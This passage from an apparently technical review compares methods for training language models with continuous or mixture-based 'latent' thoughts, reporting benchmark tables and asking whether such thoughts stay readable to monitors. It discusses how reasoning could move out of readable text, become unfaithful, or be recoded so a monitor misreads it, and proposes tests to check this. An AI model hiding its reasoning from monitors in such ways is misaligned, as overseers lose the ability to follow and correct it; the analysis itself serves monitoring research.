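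Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They averaged accuracy over five science and mathematics benchmarks, and exact matches over five sets of factual questions for which the model also received Wikipedia passages:

| Model and training | Science and mathematics | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | 60.7% | 26.1% |
| 1.5B, HRPO | 61.7% | 33.7% |
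| 3B, GRPO | 69.1% | 36.7% |
| 3B, HRPO | 70.0% | 38.0% |

HRPO's lead over GRPO in science and mathematics is smaller than it looks, because the HRPO rows combine the best result on each benchmark from runs with different settings. When Yue and colleagues varied how close to 1 the gate starts, no single setting matched the headline average. The averages ranged from 60.8% to 61.4% for the smaller model and from 69.1% to 69.6% for the larger one, so the lead was between 0 and 0.7 points. On factual questions, the smaller model's lead is still more than six points after the same correction. PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, also beat GRPO on those questions, with 30.7%, so part of that gap may reflect a weak GRPO run.

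During training on the factual questions, the average of √(1 − a²) rose steadily, even as the learning rate fell towards zero. The model may have learned to rely more on the mixtures because they were useful, or the rise may be due to weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero. Yue and colleagues chose a strong weight decay partly to push the gate towards using more of the mixture.

The published settings allow a rough estimate of that push. With a starting value of 0.95 for exp(−c × softplus(Λ)) and r = 0.5, the mixture's weight begins at about 0.22. A thousand updates at the peak learning rate would raise it to about 0.28 through weight decay alone. The measure also leaves out the gate i. If i fell while √(1 − a²) rose, the amount of mixture reaching the model might not grow.

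Completions got shorter late in training, especially in the run that started with the most mixture. Yue and colleagues suggest that the latent part carries context that the model would otherwise have to write out. If so, the printed text would become a less complete record of the reasoning as training went on. But completions also got shorter under plain GRPO, so the extra shortening is only weak evidence for this explanation.

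### What HRPO's readable text leaves out

Yue and colleagues describe their models as interpretable because the sampled tokens form readable reasoning. Most of their printed examples are easy to follow, but others are stranger. One model, asked for the sum of the proper divisors of 198, starts in English, lists the divisors in Chinese and reaches the correct answer, 270. Another, asked for the inverse of the inverse of 7, drifts into fill-in-the-blank sentences about teaching music, but its response still counts as correct.

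Text that mixes languages is still readable, and the mixing needn't come from the latent part. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which reasoned only in text, also mixed languages after reinforcement learning. The music example is more worrying because its text can't account for the answer. Either the model solved an easy problem without its reasoning, or the useful content was somewhere other than in the sampled tokens.

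Fluent English can also mislead. In another printed example, a model must decide which of two film directors died first. It writes that Miloš Forman died in 2012 and Lino Brocka in 1973, then correctly answers with Brocka's film. Forman actually died in 2018 and Brocka in 1991. Both dates are wrong even though their order is right, so the written reasoning may not be how the model reached its answer. Ordinary language models also make such errors, and one example can't show that the mixtures caused this one.

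The model receives mixtures along with the sampled tokens, but the printed text shows only the tokens, and Yue and colleagues' examples don't show what the mixtures contained. Setting a to 1 at test time would remove the mixtures and leave the text. If the answers hardly changed, a monitor could reasonably rely on the text. If accuracy fell, swapping in mixtures from another problem would help show whether the model needed their content or had only adapted to inputs of that form.

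HRPO also can't show what reinforcement learning does to Coconut or CODI thoughts. It starts from an ordinary instruction-tuned model that has never used continuous thoughts, so there are no earlier thoughts to compare with the later ones. If training gave the mixtures a meaning that can't be read from their tokens, the model would be learning a new code rather than changing an existing one.

Yue and colleagues also tried a variant that feeds back raw hidden states, as Coconut does. It produced nonsense and earned zero reward throughout. They blame the mismatch between hidden states and embeddings discussed earlier, which is plausible because this model had no curriculum to help it adapt. Switch and the chess model did have a curriculum, and both could still solve problems when GRPO began. The zero reward therefore shows how badly a model performs with hidden states when it hasn't been prepared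 for them, but it is little evidence of whether rewards damage thoughts that a model has already learned to use.

A third variant fed back only the mixture, without the sampled token. It matched HRPO for the first few hundred steps, then its reward collapsed and recovered only slowly. Yue and colleagues attribute this to noise from irrelevant tokens. The sampled token thus seems to stabilize training as well as make the text readable.

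### Training with mixtures and answering in words

In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) removed the sampled token and still trained successfully, with up to 512 thoughts per problem. They added Gaussian noise to each mixture, about a third the size of a typical embedding, so repeated attempts at a problem follow different thoughts. The noise also gives each thought a Gaussian score like the one in SLPO, so training moves the model's mixtures towards the noisy vectors that led to a correct answer.

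They compared three ways of training. One used ordinary written tokens and one used noisy mixtures. The third, which they call fuzzy, sharpened the mixture until it was practically a single token's embedding and then added noise. At test time, they tried every trained model with written tokens as well as with continuous thoughts. The results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, trained and tested on GSM8K, were:

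| Training | One attempt, in words | One attempt, in mixtures | Any of 32 correct, in words | Any of 32 correct, in mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 68.4% | 96.8% | 94.9% |
| Written tokens | 75.9% | 75.7% | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Fuzzy | 76.7% | 75.1% | 97.4% | 93.5% |
| Mixtures | 77.2% | 74.5% | 97.9% | 94.2% |

The model trained with mixtures of token embeddings did better when it reasoned in words than when it reasoned in mixtures. Reasoning in words generally worked best across the other models and benchmarks too. These models could use what they learned from the reward while writing ordinary text, so the learned reasoning doesn't depend on continuous thoughts.

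This is the most encouraging result here for readable reasoning. A developer could train with mixtures and then deploy a model that writes out its steps, as Butt and colleagues recommend. But the result doesn't show that mixtures can be translated into text. A model that writes out its reasoning solves the problem again in a different way, and the new text needn't match the mixtures it would have used. Better accuracy when the model reasons in words also doesn't show that the words accurately describe how it reached its answer.

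The fuzzy models, whose thoughts were single tokens plus noise, did about as well as the models that mixed several tokens. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the noise, which makes the model try more varied solutions. If mixing tokens adds little, it is less surprising that plain words can replace the mixture.

Mixture training also led to lower scores than ordinary training in some tests. When Llama-3.2-3B was trained on the MATH dataset and reasoned in words, it scored 44.5% on MATH-500 after mixture training and 49.1% after ordinary training. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the scores were 54.7% and 59.0%. The main advantages of mixture training were a higher chance that at least one of 32 attempts was correct and less damage to performance on other datasets. Training Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K with written tokens cut its MATH-500 score from 44.4% to 20.2%, while mixture training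 left it at 44.7%.

Butt and colleagues' program also records the most probable token at each thinking step, and it ends the thinking phase when these tokens spell "The final answer is:". The top tokens must therefore still make sense at that point, at least in the runs that stop this way. Comparing the full record with the text that the same model writes for the same problem would be an easy way to test whether the two kinds of reasoning agree.

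One could have a CODI model write out its steps before and after GRPO, since CODI keeps learning to write solutions during its supervised training. This would show whether the model can still explain a solution, but not whether its six continuous thoughts still contain that solution. The test would be harder to run on Coconut, because its curriculum gradually removes the written steps and the model may forget how to produce them.

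### SofT-GRPO's nearly discrete mixtures

Zheng and colleagues object that Butt and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the vector after the token embeddings have been mixed. Many mixtures can give the same vector, so the reward can't be traced to particular tokens. The noisy vector also almost never equals a mixture of a few token embeddings, so exact decoding into tokens is no longer guaranteed.

Their method, SofT-GRPO, adds noise to the token probabilities before mixing. For each candidate token, the program draws a random number ε from a Gumbel distribution and computes

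g = log p + ε

weights = softmax(g / τ)

The thought is the average of the token embeddings with these weights, so it is always a mixture. With Gumbel noise, the probability that "30" has the highest g equals the model's probability for "30", so the noise imitates ordinary sampling. The temperature τ controls how much the leading token dominates.

In the earlier example, "30" has a probability of 60% and "40" has 40%, so their log-probabilities are −0.51 and −0.92. Adding noise of 0.2 for "30" and 0.5 for "40" gives scores of −0.31 and −0.42. With τ = 0.1, the value that Zheng and colleagues use, the mixture is about 74% "30" and 26% "40". If the noise for "40" is 1.0 instead, its score rises to 0.08 and the mixture is 98% "40".

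Most draws look like the second one. With these two tokens, one gets more than 90% of the weight in about nine out of ten draws. Near-even mixtures are even rarer when the model gives its top token a higher probability. SofT-GRPO's thoughts are therefore usually very close to ordinary tokens. This makes them easy to read, but it also means the method rarely uses the freedom that continuous thoughts are supposed to offer.

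To train the model, the program stores g and asks how likely the updated model would have been to produce it:

log density = Σ [−(g − log p) − exp(−(g − log p))]

The sum runs over the candidate tokens, and p comes from the updated model. GRPO can use this density in its ratio because the density is computed from token probabilities, not from the vector itself. The rotations described earlier leave a Gaussian score unchanged, but they would change this density if they altered the output probabilities.

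Zheng and colleagues tested their method on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using five mathematics benchmarks. Its single-attempt accuracy was practically tied with ordinary GRPO's, averaging 0.13 points higher, but the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was correct was 2.19 points higher. The smallest model's single-attempt accuracy averaged 61.4% after training with Gumbel noise. With Gaussian noise added to the probabilities instead, it averaged 53.8%, below the 56.3% it had before training.

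SofT-GRPO training collapsed when τ was raised from 0.1 to 0.25, and also when the least likely candidate tokens were no longer excluded. The SofT-GRPO paper attributes this to thoughts that fall outside the region the model learned from ordinary embeddings. Both changes allow broader mixtures, so the method seems to be stable only while its thoughts stay close to single tokens. Coconut and CODI don't restrict their thoughts this way, so SofT-GRPO provides only limited evidence about whether their thoughts stay readable after reinforcement learning.

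Zheng and colleagues print two decoded examples. The main tokens form readable text, such as the opening "Okay, so I need to". One thought on a GSM8K problem mixes "No" and "Yeah". They found no similar mixture in the outputs of the model before reinforcement learning on any of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, so they conclude that the pattern probably emerged during that training. They interpret it as a sign that the model keeps two lines of reasoning open.

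The search is a small before-and-after comparison, which is unusual in this literature, but it covers only one pair of words. The interpretation also goes beyond what the decoded tokens show. "No" and "Yeah" often open a sentence of informal reasoning, as in "No, wait" or "Yeah, that works", and the mixture doesn't show what the model would be rejecting or accepting. Feeding in each word separately and letting the model continue would show whether they lead to different solutions. If both led to the same next step, the blend would be more like a filler word than two branches of a search.

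Llama-3.2-3B also reasoned much more briefly after SofT-GRPO, averaging 712 mixture thoughts per problem, down from 3,077 before training. Ordinary GRPO raised its average from 2,837 written tokens to 5,254. Its accuracy was about the same after either kind of training. The shorter reasoning may contain less rambling, or it may pack more into each thought, which would be harder for a monitor to follow. SofT-GRPO also shortened the other two models' reasoning, but left it slightly longer than ordinary GRPO did.

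### Latent-GRPO's three corrections

*Latent-GRPO* is closer to Coconut and CODI because its model learns to use thoughts before reinforcement learning begins. It starts from Latent-SFT, the supervised method of Deng and colleagues, which turns written solutions into shorter sequences of mixture thoughts. Each thought here combines the ten most probable tokens. Researchers can therefore compare the thoughts before and after reinforcement learning, and check them against the written steps.

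SofT-GRPO did poorly from this starting point, and *Latent-GRPO* makes three changes to it. The first is to give any attempt that reaches the length limit an advantage of zero and leave it out of the group's mean, so that unfinished attempts can't distort the comparison between finished ones.

The second corrects the updates that went in the wrong direction, where a token with negative Gumbel noise became less likely even when the answer was correct. *Latent-GRPO* limits the noise to the range from −1.5 to 3, then adds slightly more than 1.5 so that it is always positive. Adding the same amount to every token's score changes the update but not the mixture. With an advantage of +1, noise of −0.5 used to give an update of −0.65. After the shift, the noise is about 1.0 and the update is 1 − exp(−1.0), or +0.63.

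The third change is meant to prevent the harmful blends described earlier, such as one between 30 and 40. These blends are most likely at the first thought, because every attempt starts from the same question. Among the correct attempts, *Latent-GRPO* therefore uses the first thought only from the one with the highest average log-probability. It uses all later thoughts, because the attempts have diverged by then.

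The easier benchmarks used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and the harder ones a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics. GSM8K-Aug is a version of GSM8K with many more training problems. Accuracy on a single attempt was:

| Model | GSM8K-Aug | Average, four easier benchmarks | MATH-500 | Average, four harder benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, before RL | 49.5% | 52.7% | 67.4% | 29.9% |
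| Written reasoning, after GRPO | 62.3% | 58.0% | 75.2% | 37.5% |
| Mixtures, before RL | 47.6% | 50.5% | 64.9% | 27.0% |
| Mixtures, after SofT-GRPO | 48.3% | 50.7% | 60.6% | 24.4% |
| Mixtures, after *Latent-GRPO* | 66.3% | 58.3% | 80.4% | 41.7% |

These are the largest gains from reinforcement learning on continuous thoughts in the experiments described so far, and continuous thoughts outperformed written reasoning on the harder problems. The reasoning was also shorter, averaging 21 thoughts instead of 94 tokens on the easier benchmarks and 1,649 instead of 5,466 on the harder ones.

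On GSM8K-Aug, accuracy rose by almost 19 points while the average number of thoughts rose only from 22.0 to 23.8. Some of that gain could come from the model using its thoughts better when it writes the answer. If the thoughts themselves improved, they may contain the right intermediate results more often, and the tokens should then match the written solution better than before. Or the model may use the proportions of the ten tokens to encode information that can't be read from the tokens themselves. The difference matters for monitoring, because in the second case the match could get worse as accuracy rises.

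*Latent-GRPO* doesn't report what its thoughts decode to before or after reinforcement learning. The two stages would be easy to compare because the program already computes the ten tokens and their weights at every step. For problems that the model solves at both stages, one could count how often the expected numbers appear among the ten tokens, then swap numbers in the mixtures to see whether the answers change to match. Because the model learned its thoughts from written solutions, this would be the best available test of whether an outcome reward preserves the meaning of readable thoughts.

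Even a clear result would not apply directly to hidden-state thoughts. The thoughts in *Latent-GRPO* pass through the output layer before going back into the model, so a rotation that made this layer map them to the wrong tokens would also change the next input. A Coconut thought skips the output layer, so later computation can adapt to the rotated vector without involving any tokens.

### When thoughts leave the vocabulary

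Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2026), in *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts*, deliberately loosen the connection to words. Their August 2026 method, Soft Latent Thinking, stops using the output layer during reasoning and replaces it with a smaller component that has two matrices:

p = softmax(W_enc h)

s = W_decᵀ y

Here h is the last hidden state, y is the set of weights after adding Gumbel noise to log p as in SofT-GRPO, and s is the next input. In the smaller of the two models, the component selects from 12,288 entries instead of a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so each step takes less compute. The model switches back to the ordinary output layer for the final answer.

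Before training, every entry corresponds to a common token. The row for "30" in W_enc is copied from that token's row in the output layer, and its row in W_dec is copied from the token's embedding. The thoughts therefore start as readable mixtures of token embeddings. Reinforcement learning then changes both matrices freely, so the entry that began as "30" need not keep that meaning.

This removes one of the main obstacles to recoding described earlier, because W_enc and W_dec are used only for thoughts and can change without affecting the text. Swapping the entries for "30" and "40" in both matrices would leave every thought vector and every answer the same, but a monitor that relied on the original labels would read each number as the other. Small training steps are unlikely to produce such a swap. They seem more likely to make an entry drift gradually toward a meaning that no single token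 has.

Comparing s with the original token embeddings would be safer than trusting the labels, because it uses the vector that the model receives. Koriagin and colleagues already do this for one token. Their program ends the reasoning when a thought's cosine similarity to the embedding of a chosen token, such as the marker that closes the thinking phase, passes a threshold. The similarity typically stays below 0.2 during the reasoning and rises sharply near the end. At least one token therefore stays recognisable, but the program relies on that token to end the reasoning and doesn't rely on "30" in the same way.

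The extra freedom made single attempts less accurate and sets of attempts more successful:

| Model and method | One attempt | Any of 32 correct |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B, SofT-GRPO | 61.4% | 85.2% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, Soft Latent Thinking | 57.3% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3B, SofT-GRPO | 32.8% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3B, Soft Latent Thinking | 26.6% | 60.7% |

Tying thoughts less closely to the vocabulary therefore did not generally improve accuracy. If that pattern holds, developers who mainly want correct first answers have little reason to give up decodable mixtures, although they might still do so to reduce the compute needed per step.

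*Token Assorted* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compresses stretches of written reasoning into discrete latent codes from a learned codebook and adds those codes to the model's vocabulary. The model can then produce a code in the same way that it produces a word. Each code has a probability, so GRPO could reinforce it without added noise. A program can also log the exact sequence of codes.

But a reader can't tell what "417" means without the decoder that learned to reconstruct text from the codes, and this decoder has the same weakness as SIM-CoT's. If reinforcement learning taught the model to use code 417 for a different kind of step, the decoder could keep producing sensible text with the old meaning. A monitor would need to swap codes between problems to check whether the decoded text still matched how the model used them.
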